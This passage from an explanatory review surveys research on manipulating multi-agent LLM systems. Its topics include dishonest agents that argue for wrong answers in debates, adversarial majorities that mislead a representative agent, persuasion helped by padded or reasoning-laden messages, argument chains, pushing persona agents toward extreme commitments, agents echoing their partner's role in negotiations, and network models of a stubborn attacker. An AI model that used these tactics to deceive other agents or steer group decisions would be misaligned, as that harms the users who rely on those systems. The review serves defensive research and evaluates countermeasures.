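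The researchers measured the harm differently, using the *harmful-revision rate*, the share of changed answers that end up wrong after the first exchange. Unlike a count of harmful flips, it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. For the Llama 70B agents, it was 89.1% in the original group, 35.2% with the honest newcomer and 90.0% with the adversarial one. The 0.9-point increase with the adversary understates the harm because the rate doesn't reflect how many answers changed. Agents in the original group changed 12% of their answers, and agents facing the adversary changed 44%. Changes to a wrong answer therefore rose from 11% to 40% of all answers.

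The choice of measure affects the practical advice. Suppose a developer wants to add a model to a group but can't be sure that it is honest. On average, adding it does more good than harm as long as the chance that it is adversarial stays below

help forgone / (help forgone + harm added).

Nilayam and colleagues use the harmful-revision rate to put this threshold at about 98% for Llama 70B, 88% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for the small models. The same formula gives 59%, 96% and 34%, respectively, with the final accuracies in the table. A developer who adds an unknown model to a group of small ones therefore has much less room for error than the published thresholds imply.

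In further tests, the adversary was a dishonest copy of the group's own model, so it had no advantage in ability. Nilayam and colleagues measured how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on problems that all the honest agents had first answered correctly. With Llama 70B on hard mathematics, the dishonest copy raised this rate from 13.6% to 30.8%. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 0.4% to 7.3% on SciBench, a set of scientific problems, but only from 8.7% to 9.1% on hard mathematics.

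GPT-4.1's overall result on hard mathematics was stable, but many individual answers differed depending on whether the adversary was present. In 78 cases, an honest agent finished a debate with a wrong answer when the adversary was present but with the right one when it was absent. The reverse happened in another 78 cases. The adversary kept honest agents from finding the right answer in some debates, but in others its presence seems to have kept them from replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

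Nilayam and colleagues left the dishonest copy in place and replaced one of the honest copies with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The share of problems on which an honest agent gave up a correct answer fell to 6.1% in the Llama group, and to 2.6% on SciBench and 5.4% on hard mathematics in the GPT-4.1 groups. They conclude that a diverse group better resists a dishonest agent already in it. The Llama result probably overstates the benefit of diversity, because gpt-oss-120b seems much better at mathematics than Llama 70B and its answers count among those of the honest agents.

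### One agent that decides after hearing five peers

A user may deal with a single agent that consults others and then answers on their behalf. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *representative agent*. In the paper's experiments, the representative agent reads an answer and a short reason from each of five peers, in random order, and then decides once, without further discussion. Honest peers try to answer the question, while adversarial peers all argue for the same wrong option.

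In the main test, the representative and its peers all ran on the same model, and the researchers varied the number of adversaries. These are the representative's scores on the social science questions of MMLU-Pro:

| Peers | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (working alone) | 72.8% | 66.5% | 61.0% |
| 5 honest | 75.0% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| 4 honest, 1 adversarial | 75.0% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
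| 3 honest, 2 adversarial | 73.5% | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| 2 honest, 3 adversarial | 66.0% | 51.0% | 36.0% |
| 1 honest, 4 adversarial | 54.5% | 35.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 adversarial | 41.5% | 16.5% | 0.5% |

One or two adversaries had little effect on accuracy, but it dropped once they formed a majority. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, showed the same pattern on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text doesn't settle the matter and the right answer is "unknown". On the ambiguous questions about race, o4-mini scored 98.6% with two adversaries and 66.8% with three.

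A majority vote among the peers would have done worse than GPT-4o. Once three of the five peers back the same wrong option, a vote always picks it, but GPT-4o still answered 66% of the questions correctly. When all five peers were adversaries, GPT-4o could be right only by rejecting everything it had read, and it did so 41.5% of the time.

Each added adversary replaces an honest peer, so here too a lower score could reflect lost help or active harm. Five honest peers raised GPT-4o's score by only 2.2 points over working alone, while five adversaries lowered it by 31.3, so most of the damage was active harm. The design can't show whether accuracy dropped at three adversaries because of their number or because only two honest peers remained to contradict them. To find out, researchers would have to add adversaries while keeping the number of honest peers fixed.

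The representative's instructions also complicate the result. It was told to base its answer on the other agents' responses and to combine them into one conclusion, so an agent that follows the majority is partly following instructions.

Ko and colleagues varied the adversaries' apparent expertise by changing the model behind them. The representative saw only their messages, so any difference had to come from the text. On MMLU-Pro, a Qwen 7B representative scored 29.9% against three Qwen 7B adversaries and 22.6% against three Qwen 14B adversaries. A Qwen 14B representative scored 31.3% against three Qwen 14B adversaries and 37.4% against three Qwen 7B adversaries. Ability wasn't the only factor, since GPT-4o did slightly less damage to the Qwen 7B representative (25.2%) than Qwen 14B did. The researchers suspect models find arguments in their own family's style more persuasive. Stronger models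 may also be better at keeping up a lie.

Ko and colleagues varied the length of a single adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the honest peers kept to one sentence. Longer arguments lowered Qwen 14B's accuracy on the clear BBQ questions by about 10 points (from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender, for example). Accuracy hardly changed on the ambiguous questions and fell by less than 2 points on MMLU-Pro. Ko and colleagues suggest that one long-winded peer can be as disruptive as a larger group of adversaries, but their figures show a smaller effect. Adding a second adversary with a one-sentence argument lowered accuracy on the same gender questions by 16 points. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the bias toward length that models show in one-to-one exchanges.

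Three adversaries each used a different persuasive style, stressing their credentials, their logic or the emotional side of the matter. No style made them more effective against Qwen 7B, and its accuracy rose slightly on some questions. Appeals to credentials and logic lowered Qwen 14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but had no effect on clear ones. The adversaries in the comparison group already had instructions to be persuasive, so these figures measure only the added effect of each style.

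### Argument quality, confidence or numbers

The number of dishonest agents has the clearest effect. GPT-4o resisted a lone adversary in the debates of Amayuelas and colleagues, and in the table above it lost nothing when one of its five peers was adversarial. It lost 9 points with three adversaries and more than 33 with five. GPT-4.1 also kept its final score against a single liar. Fairly capable models seem able to dismiss one dishonest peer but not a dishonest majority. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than these and may be harder to fool.

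A dishonest agent can win a debate without a majority. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) set one truthful agent against one that defended a falsehood, with the same model as judge. Even small models sometimes persuaded the judge to accept the falsehood.

Adding more dishonest agents does not always do more harm. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested a leader agent that solved a problem by consulting advisers, some of them misleading. In most tests, the leader ran on GPT-4o mini and had to calculate the pressure lost by water moving slowly through a pipe. The misleading adviser argued for a wrong friction formula, which gives 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32. Two misleading advisers fooled the leader less often than one, perhaps because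 they supported each other too obviously.

The order in which advisers spoke mattered more. A misleading adviser never fooled the leader when a helpful one had spoken first, but succeeded in 30% of runs when it spoke first. Both groups contained the same two advisers, so the loss of a helpful adviser can't explain the difference. But most of these results come from about 30 repetitions of one problem, and a different wrong formula might have fooled the leader more or less often.

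The evidence on whether argument quality matters depends on what "quality" means. Nilayam and colleagues varied how much argument their adversary offered. Honest GPT-4.1 agents lost correct answers on 7.5% of problems when the adversary gave only a wrong answer, 5.4% when it asserted the answer confidently, 5.8% when it gave a short rationale, and 10.0% when it invented an elaborate derivation, which is no consistent trend. The researchers infer that the presence of a committed wrong peer matters more than its reasoning. But the problems were hard mathematics, where a dishonest copy of GPT-4.1 had barely raised such losses, so the test shows that elaborate arguments also failed there and is little evidence about settings where adversaries succeed.

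How hard an error is to spot seems to matter more than how elaborately an agent defends it. When Wiesmeier and colleagues asked how far a loaded beam would bend, an adviser that used the formula for the wrong shape of beam fooled the leader less than 10% of the time. One that used the right shape but the wrong axis succeeded significantly more often. In a division problem, the leader accepted a wrong result in 50% of runs because it looked like a rounded version of the right one, compared with less than 15% in the other basic mathematics problems. This may help explain why Ko and colleagues' stronger models made better adversaries, since they can presumably write a more plausible case for a wrong option.

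None of these studies isolates the effect of confidence. Most of the adversaries sounded confident, and a confident assertion misled GPT-4.1 no more than a bare wrong answer did. There is some evidence that committing to one answer helps a dishonest agent. In Wiesmeier and colleagues' study, an adviser that offered several wrong alternatives misled the leader in only 7% of runs.

Warnings had a much stronger effect in the engineering tests than in the 2024 debates. Without a warning, the leader accepted the wrong formula in every run. With a warning about misleading advice in its instructions, it rejected the formula in 47% of runs. GPT-4o and o3-mini never accepted the formula when given the same warning, although GPT-4o still calculated the right answer only 62% of the time. When all the advisers were honest, however, the leader with the warning kept looking for a liar and more often failed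 to reach a decision.

### Counting positions instead of reading arguments

If persuasive text is the danger, a group can leave it out of the final decision. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, tested groups of three models in which one was persistently dishonest. On one dataset, the dishonest member misled a model that read and combined the members' arguments more often than it misled a plain vote. Their alternative ignores the arguments and records only which answers each member proposed, challenged or conceded. It then weights each member by its past reliability. Estimating that reliability takes about 25 questions with known answers.

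When each member votes for one of two answers, the vote of a member that is right with probability r gets the weight ln(r / (1 − r)). An agent that is wrong more than half the time has a negative weight, so its vote for an answer counts as evidence against that answer. Suppose two honest members are each right 60% of the time and a liar is right 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.41, 0.41 and −1.39. If one honest member chooses A while the other and the liar choose B, a majority vote picks B. The weighted scores are 0.41 for A and 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98 for B, so the weighted vote picks A. A group that weights votes this way can therefore be more accurate with a consistent liar than without one.

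This protection depends on the liar being consistent. An agent that answers honestly while the group estimates its reliability, then starts lying, stays trusted until someone measures its reliability again. Liars that swap positions are also harder to identify, because the method ties each reliability score to a fixed position in the group.

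## Two agents disagree: which one gives way, and to what

When several advisers speak, the outcome depends on how many there are and the order they speak in, as well as on what they say. Researchers can remove the effects of number and order by studying a single exchange between one speaker and one listener. They can then ask whether the result depends more on the speaker or the listener, and what in the message persuades the listener.

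### Measuring one exchange

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* covers seven models with public weights: Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Llama 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The models labeled texts as sarcastic or literal, labeled statements as positive or negative, and answered yes-or-no common-sense questions, giving a short explanation with each answer. When two models disagreed, one of them, the listener, saw its own answer again next to the answer and explanation of the other, the speaker, and then chose again.

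A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the researchers ran each step ten times and compared probabilities:

shift = P(label, after reading a speaker that argues for it) − P(label, alone)

Suppose a listener on its own calls a text sarcastic in two runs and literal in eight. After reading a speaker's argument for "sarcastic", it says "sarcastic" in nine runs out of ten, a shift of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the speaker, like the listener, gave both labels, the researchers also test the other direction. If the listener says "literal" every time after reading an argument for "literal", that shift is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The *influence score* for this text is the sum of the two shifts, 0.9 out of a possible 1. If the argument for "sarcastic" had instead reduced the "sarcastic" answers from two to none, the shift of −0.2 would count as *backfiring*, which the study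 records separately.

Most pairs of models had influence scores above 0.5. Listeners hardly shifted when the speaker agreed with them, which suggests that the disagreement caused the shifts. But the researchers ran that check only on sarcasm, and they included no condition in which the listener reconsidered alone. In the GPT-4o debates described earlier, reconsidering alone accounted for more than half of the changed answers.

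### What predicts who gives way

The table gives the average influence score of the largest model from each family when it listened to the other three.

| Listener | Sarcasm | Common sense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama 70B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Across models and tasks, models that gave the same answer more consistently were more susceptible to influence (a rank correlation of 0.61). On sarcasm, gpt-oss-20b gave mixed labels to 58% of the texts and was the hardest model to influence, while Gemma 27B gave mixed labels to about 2% and was the easiest.

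A model can answer consistently without having a reason for its answer. Gemma 27B gave one particular label every time to 92% of the sarcasm texts, although the data were split about evenly between the two labels. A model that falls back on a default label will repeat it ten times out of ten and still have no reason to offer for it when a peer disagrees.

Scores varied more between listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than between speakers (0.10). A model can have both abilities, since Gemma 27B was also one of the more persuasive speakers.

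Model size was a poor predictor of which agent gave way. When a small and a large model from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models influenced the large ones about as much as the large ones influenced them, or more. Only the small Qwen model was weak at persuading its larger counterpart. However, small speakers caused stronger backfiring, perhaps because a poor explanation makes the listener surer of its own answer. Backfiring occurred in 7–15% of exchanges, depending on the task, and was strongest in Qwen 72B.

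According to the paper's discussion, shifts were larger on harder tasks, but the scores in the table show the opposite. They average 0.49 on sarcasm, the hardest task, 0.58 on common sense and 0.67 on sentiment, the easiest.

Some of what looks like a model's character depends on the prompt. On sarcasm, Llama 70B had little influence on Qwen 72B (0.13). When the researchers removed Qwen's own earlier answer from the prompt, the score rose to 0.76. Removing both models' explanations and leaving only the labels raised it from 0.13 to 0.53. So Qwen held its position largely because the prompt included that position and the reasons for it. Qwen's influence on Llama was 0.53 with or without Llama's earlier answer in the prompt.

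The researchers also compared pairs of different models with pairs of copies. When paired with a different model instead of a copy, gpt-oss-20b was less susceptible (by 17–79%, depending on the task) and Llama 70B was more susceptible (by 14–27%). This comparison is shaky because the two kinds of pair argued about different texts. Two copies of a model can disagree only on texts where the model gives mixed answers, while two different models can also disagree on texts where each answers consistently.

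These scores don't measure which agent was right. After the exchange, accuracy mostly rose on sarcasm and generally fell on sentiment, where the listener had less to learn. Small listeners gained more from large speakers than large listeners did from small speakers.

### Length, repetition and visible reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested only cases in which yielding is a mistake. They took MMLU exam questions that the listener had answered correctly, and told the speaker to treat a wrong option as completely true and persuade others of it. Some of their seven models are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, or "thinking", before they answer. Developers can turn thinking off in three of them, and the speaker's thinking can be kept private or included with its message.

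Speakers persuaded listeners more often when they sent their thinking along, by 21 percentage points on average. When speakers kept their thinking private, it lowered the success rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 for the small Hunyuan-7B. Switching on thinking in the listener reduced wrong persuasion by 3.4 points when the speaker kept its reasoning private and by 10.4 points when the speaker sent it.

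If thinking in private doesn't make a speaker's message more convincing, the gain from sending that thinking may have little to do with better arguments. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having Hunyuan-7B speak to Qwen2.5-7B and replacing the reasoning in the message with other text, such as padding, random tokens or the conclusion repeated. These three replacements were as long as the original reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens.

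| What went out with the argument | Correct answers abandoned for the speaker's option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The speaker's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Blank padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding gave most of the benefit of real reasoning, and the rate of successful persuasion rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding to 67.8% with 1,000. Repetition seems less important than the table suggests. When the researchers kept the total length fixed and filled the rest with padding, stating the conclusion once worked in about 73% of cases, and stating it ten times did no better. The benefit came from a long message that included an extra statement of the conclusion.

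The last row shows that the content of a message still matters. Borrowed reasoning made the message less convincing than no reasoning at all, probably because it conflicted with the argument next to it. Listeners apparently notice contradictions more readily than missing reasons.

A similar effect may explain the success of gpt-oss-20b in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*. Its explanations averaged 23 words, while Llama 70B's averaged 7. The researchers swapped the two models' answers, so that each saw the other's answer as its own and its own as the peer's. Llama's influence score fell from 0.58 to 0.43 and that of gpt-oss rose from 0.11 to 0.39, so both tended to favor whatever gpt-oss had written. But gpt-oss's explanations also contained reasons, while Llama often just asserted a label, so length can't explain the whole effect.

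The high rates in the table may partly reflect two features of the test. First, the correct answer was always option A and the false one always option D, and models may favour certain positions. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the letters, the pattern across models held but the rates changed. Second, the prompt left out the listener's own first answer. Qwen 72B became far easier to influence when it could no longer see its earlier answer, so agents that keep a record of their own views may resist better than these listeners did.

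### When an argument passes through several agents

An agent may be able to reach its target only through other agents. Zhao and colleagues built chains in which each agent heard the argument, gave its own answer and then argued for that answer to the next agent. Persuasion stops partway if an agent in the middle isn't convinced, or is convinced but argues badly.

On exam questions, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B directly in 54.2% of cases, but in only 19.6% when Llama 3 8B stood between them. On matters of opinion, a similar chain did slightly better than the direct exchange (65.5% against 63.9%), a difference too small to mean much. Longer chains gave clearer results. Here Llama 3 8B tried to influence DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model:

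| Steps from first speaker to DeepSeek-R1 | Matters of opinion | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| 3, with the middle agents in another order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 5.7% |

The researchers suggest that the intermediate agents restate an opinion in a style that suits the final recipient, while factual arguments lose precision along the way. A simpler possibility for the opinions is that DeepSeek-R1 receives only the last intermediate agent's message, and that agent is more persuasive than Llama. The drop after a change of order fits this explanation, since a different order can put a different agent last. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing how well each intermediate agent persuades DeepSeek-R1 on its own.

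### Reinforcing a belief the agent already has

So far the speaker has always contradicted the listener. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared arguing against an agent's view with the easier task of pushing the agent further in a direction it already favours.

The target was Llama 3.1 8B, playing one of 3,309 human personas. Each persona took its age, job, religion, politics and other traits from one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, an American opinion survey. A second copy of the model, the influencer, first chatted with the target to find a belief that mattered to it, such as "Retirement enhances quality of life." The target also picked, from a list of ten, the belief it cared about least, such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches." The influencer then tried to make one of these beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn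 conversation. The paper calls work on the important belief *resonance* and uses "persuasion" only for work on the unimportant one, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning in this subject.

Every five turns, the target answered questions that stayed out of the conversation's record. It rated how important the belief was and how warmly it felt toward supporters and opponents. It also stated how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for the belief. In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. The researchers compared the two approaches by a difference in differences:

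Δ = (resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control)

If, compared with neutral talk, reinforcing an important belief added ten hours a week to the target's commitment and promoting an unimportant one added four, Δ would be six hours a week.

Both approaches made the target more extreme on all six measures, and Δ was positive on each. A related belief that the influencer hadn't targeted moved with the important one, while the unimportant belief stayed low. The researchers also tried flattery, emotional support, unverified claims and several other tactics on the important beliefs. All worked better than neutral talk, but none was best on every measure. A repeat with Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

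The conclusion that agents are easier to push further in the direction they already lean than to turn around is plausible, but the comparison is not quite fair. The important beliefs concerned subjects such as work, family and money, while the unimportant ones concerned preferences such as tea or coffee. A persona has less reason to fight over tea, however skilled the influencer is. A fairer test would compare a belief the persona cherishes with an equally serious one it doesn't yet hold.

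Another doubt is that some targets may simply have moved toward figures they had heard, because the questionnaire asked for the same quantities that the influencer's instructions specified. Under those instructions, the influencer would spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief, and felt 100 degrees of warmth toward supporters and none toward opponents. The neutral influencer would spend no time or money and felt equal warmth toward both groups. Seckin and colleagues cite the results for the related belief as evidence of a deeper change, but an agent could carry the same figures over to a similar belief.

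The largest limitation is that the targets were small models playing human personas. They could not actually give money or go to war. Late in the conversations, the models dropped the role in 6–8% of their answers and explained that they were AIs. The researchers state that such agents are not models of people. The results apply most directly to personal agents that imitate their user's opinions, but even there, the experiment measured only what agents said they would do.

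### Taking over the partner's role

An agent can also give way when nobody is trying to change its mind. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) had one agent buy a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies from another. Each agent had private instructions, its own tools and a score to maximise. An agent echoes when it abandons its assigned role and speaks or acts as its partner would.

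In one conversation, a hotel agent confirmed a guest's booking, and the guest's agent confirmed it again and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy battery cells, but when the supplier said it lacked details, o3 wrote a formal sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

The study covers over 2,500 conversations between 22 versions of the customer and three of the seller. In another setting, the agents played a patient and a doctor.

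| Model | Buying and selling | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% in each setting | 15–18% |
| GPT-4o | 58% cars, 25% hotels, 17% supplies | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | none |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | none |

GPT-4o read the transcripts to produce these rates, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. The rates depend somewhat on which model is the judge. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 found it in 46%.

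Echoing began at about the eighth turn on average. More reasoning did not prevent it. Models echoed in 37.7% of conversations without reasoning and in 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Telling the customer agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success reduced echoing only modestly. Having each agent state its role in a separate field of every message reduced the rate to 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Inserting reminders of the role into the conversation history failed because agents began copying them into their messages.

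It is doubtful that this counts as deference. Customers echoed more than sellers did, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that this is because models are mostly trained to be the assistant who serves someone. A customer that starts offering help may be returning to its usual role, prompted by the seller's messages. If agents just copied whoever they talked to, sellers should start talking like customers about as often. But the sellers ran on only three models, so the asymmetry is only suggestive.

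The harm is also uncertain. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, so a developer who counts completed deals would miss the problem. Echoing need not lead to worse terms, although the researchers argue that it does. In one conversation, the seller asked $35,500 for a car and $500 more for a camera. The customer agent, mistakenly talking like a salesman, said it could include the camera for $35,000 in total. The seller agreed, which saved the customer agent's principal $1,000.

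### Is a stronger model a safer listener?

Some evidence suggests that weaker models give way more often. Zhao and colleagues found this among listeners in their exam-question tests, where the speaker's ability made little difference. Smaller models also gave way more often under group pressure. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with no ally among seven peers conformed to a wrong answer 27.8% of the time if they had at most 4 billion parameters, 10.4% at 7–14 billion and 7.1% at 27 billion or more.

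Part of the advantage may come from how the exam test selects its questions. It uses only questions that the listener first answered correctly, and a weak model's correct answers include more lucky guesses, which are reasonable to abandon. Strength should also help most on questions where stronger models have more knowledge. A large model is more likely to have learned a fact tested in an exam, but it may be no more certain than a small one whether a stranger's remark was sarcastic. That would explain why size protected listeners on MMLU but not in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*.

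Evidence from newer models suggests that whether a model gives way depends more on the particular model than on its rank. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models playing a user tried to change an assistant's opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave way about as rarely as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, in 6–27% of cases across the three persuaders. Stronger persuaders did better, though, when the assistant already had an opinion. *Inter-Agent Influence* reports that persuasion by Gemini 3.1 worked well on Gemma 4 31B in one environment but backfired in another. In the second environment, it had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini.

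How often a listener gives way on one kind of question is also a weak guide to how often it will on another. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer overturned 22.8% of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, averaged over 23 open models. When the models had to recall a fact without answer options, the figure was 71.0%. Echoing is a further weakness, unrelated to knowledge, since o3 presumably knew what a buyer does.

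A listener that never yields misses every chance to switch from a wrong answer to a right one, so being hard to persuade does not by itself make a listener safe. Such a model would still get a perfect score on Zhao and colleagues' exam test, because the test has no questions on which the listener should yield.

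## One agent that never changes its mind in a network of agents

When a group talks for several rounds, an agent that never yields can influence members it doesn't address, because the agents that hear it move toward its opinion and then pass their new opinions on to others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* using the *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990 to describe how opinions change in human groups.

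Someone may make an agent stubborn on purpose. In *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a statement on the German science news service idw, Abedini gives the example that when agents from several companies work together, one company might configure its agent to steer the group's decision in the company's favor.

### Where opinions settle

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. An agent's opinion is the probability it gives to B, so 0 means certainty that A is right and 1 means certainty that B is right. In each round, every agent updates its opinion by the same rule:

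new opinion = stubbornness × initial opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × weighted average of the opinions heard

In symbols, for agent i in round t:

xᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

- xᵢ(t) is the agent's opinion in round t.
- sᵢ is its initial opinion, formed before it reads any messages.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, from 0 (no pull back to the initial opinion) to 1 (no change at all).
- wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j's latest opinion. The weights add up to 1, and an agent's own latest opinion counts among those it hears.

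Abedini and colleagues use separate terms for an agent's stubbornness and the weight it gives its own latest opinion. This weight slows changes in the agent's opinion, but only stubbornness pulls that opinion back toward its initial value.

Now suppose that a fixed agent with stubbornness 1 stays at 1, while several identical honest agents start at 0. Each honest agent gives weight w to the fixed agent and shares the remaining 1 − w among the honest agents, including itself. Because the honest agents are identical, they always hold the same opinion, x. They have reached their resting point when another round would leave x unchanged:

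x = γ × 0 + (1 − γ) × [w × 1 + (1 − w) × x]

Solving for x gives

x = (1 − γ)w / (γ + (1 − γ)w)

If two honest agents have stubbornness 0.2 and each gives weight 1/3 to the fixed agent, their opinion after one round is 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.27. In the next round, they also hear each other's changed opinions, so they move to 0.8 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.27) ≈ 0.41. Each later step is smaller, and their opinions settle at about 0.57.

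| Honest agents | Weight on the fixed agent | Stubbornness | Where the honest agents settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.57 |

Without stubbornness, any number of honest agents eventually agree completely with the fixed agent, though a larger group takes longer. After ten rounds, two honest agents would be at 0.98 and ten would be at 0.61. With some stubbornness, a larger group resists better, but only if the extra agents reduce the weight each honest agent gives the fixed one. If ten honest agents still give it a weight of 1/3, they settle at 0.57, just as two do.

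An honest agent switches its answer from A to B if its opinion rises above 0.5. This happens when the fixed agent's weight, w, is greater than γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the honest agent's stubbornness. The honest agent therefore switches if its stubbornness is below 0.25 when w is 1/3, or below about 0.08 when w is 1/11.

Stubbornness reduces good influence as well as bad, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. If B is correct, the same numbers show how much one well-informed agent can teach a group that starts out wrong. Two agents with no stubbornness learn the right answer completely, while two with stubbornness 0.5 move only a quarter of the way toward it.

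Agents can avoid this trade-off by adjusting the weights they give one another, if they know whom to trust. With stubbornness 0.2, honest agents settle at 0.17 when they give a liar a weight of 0.05, and move to 0.76 when they give a correct agent a weight of 0.8. Training agents to resist selectively has the same aim.

### How well the model fits language models

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups of four, six or eight agents, one of which was adversarial. All agents in a group ran on the same language model: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 or Ministral 3 14B. The groups discussed 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 from ToolBench, where they had to pick the right software tool from five names. The adversarial agent received a random wrong answer and defended it as its own. In each of ten rounds, every agent gave an answer, its reasons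 and a probability for each option.

The researchers fitted the formula afterwards, choosing the stubbornness and weights that best reproduced the probabilities the agents stated; the agents didn't use it themselves. The fitted formula explained 85% (Ministral) to 98% (Gemini) of the variation in opinions. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three. Opinions usually settled within ten rounds, so predicting no further change might also have worked well.

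The instructions may also have improved the fit, because an agent that follows them will behave somewhat like the formula. Highly agreeable agents were told to shift their beliefs by 70–80% when a peer gave any reasoning. Moderately agreeable agents were told to shift by 30–40% if a peer exposed a real flaw, and by at most 5–10% otherwise.

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that these instructions aren't the only reason for the good fit. Its agents were given roles, communication styles or neither, and the model still reproduced their stated probabilities with small errors. However, the best-fitting stubbornness and weights varied from question to question. The model therefore describes a discussion well after the fact, but one measurement of an agent's stubbornness may not predict how it will behave on the next question.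 The groups, which contained no adversary, also consistently reached consensus, although the model predicts lasting disagreement when agents with different initial opinions are stubborn.

A rule in which agents simply average opinions, with no pull toward their initial one, seems to describe language models less well. Abedini and colleagues report that this rule did not accurately match the behavior of the agents in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026).

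### Stubbornness or the model's own view

An agent that returns to its first answer may be holding on to its position, or its model may tend to produce that answer regardless of what the agent said before. Abedini and colleagues can't easily separate these explanations, because an honest agent's first answer also came from the model.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, could, because they assigned the initial opinions. Groups of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. The researchers then added a further term to the rule, a pull toward one opinion shared by all the agents:

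new opinion = stubbornness × initial opinion + bias weight × shared opinion + remaining weight × average of the opinions heard

Initial opinions had a weight of at most 0.04, and including them barely improved the predictions. The shared opinion had a weight of 0.17–0.37, and including it cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Neighbors hardly influenced Llama agents on any topic. Gemma agents mostly followed the shared opinion on vaccines but gave more weight to their neighbors on gun control. The shared opinion may partly reflect the prompts or the way the researchers scored the messages, so it isn't a pure measure of the model's beliefs.

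If the two honest agents in the example have a bias weight of 0.2 instead of a stubbornness of 0.2, they still settle at 0.57 when the model favours A. When it favours B, they move all the way to 1, although they started at 0. The effect of an attack therefore depends on the model's own view, which protects the group when it is right and helps the attacker when it is wrong in the direction the attacker wants.

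### The attacker's place in the network

In a *complete* network, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent. In a *star*, the outer agents exchange messages only with a central agent, called the hub. Systems in which one agent assigns tasks and collects the results often have this shape.

Abedini and colleagues compared three positions for the attacker in groups of six. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. They counted only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. Unlike a fall in group accuracy, this rate excludes the attacker's own vote.

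The middle column below shows the formula's result for each position, with stubbornness set to 0.2 and equal weight on every opinion an agent sees, including its own.

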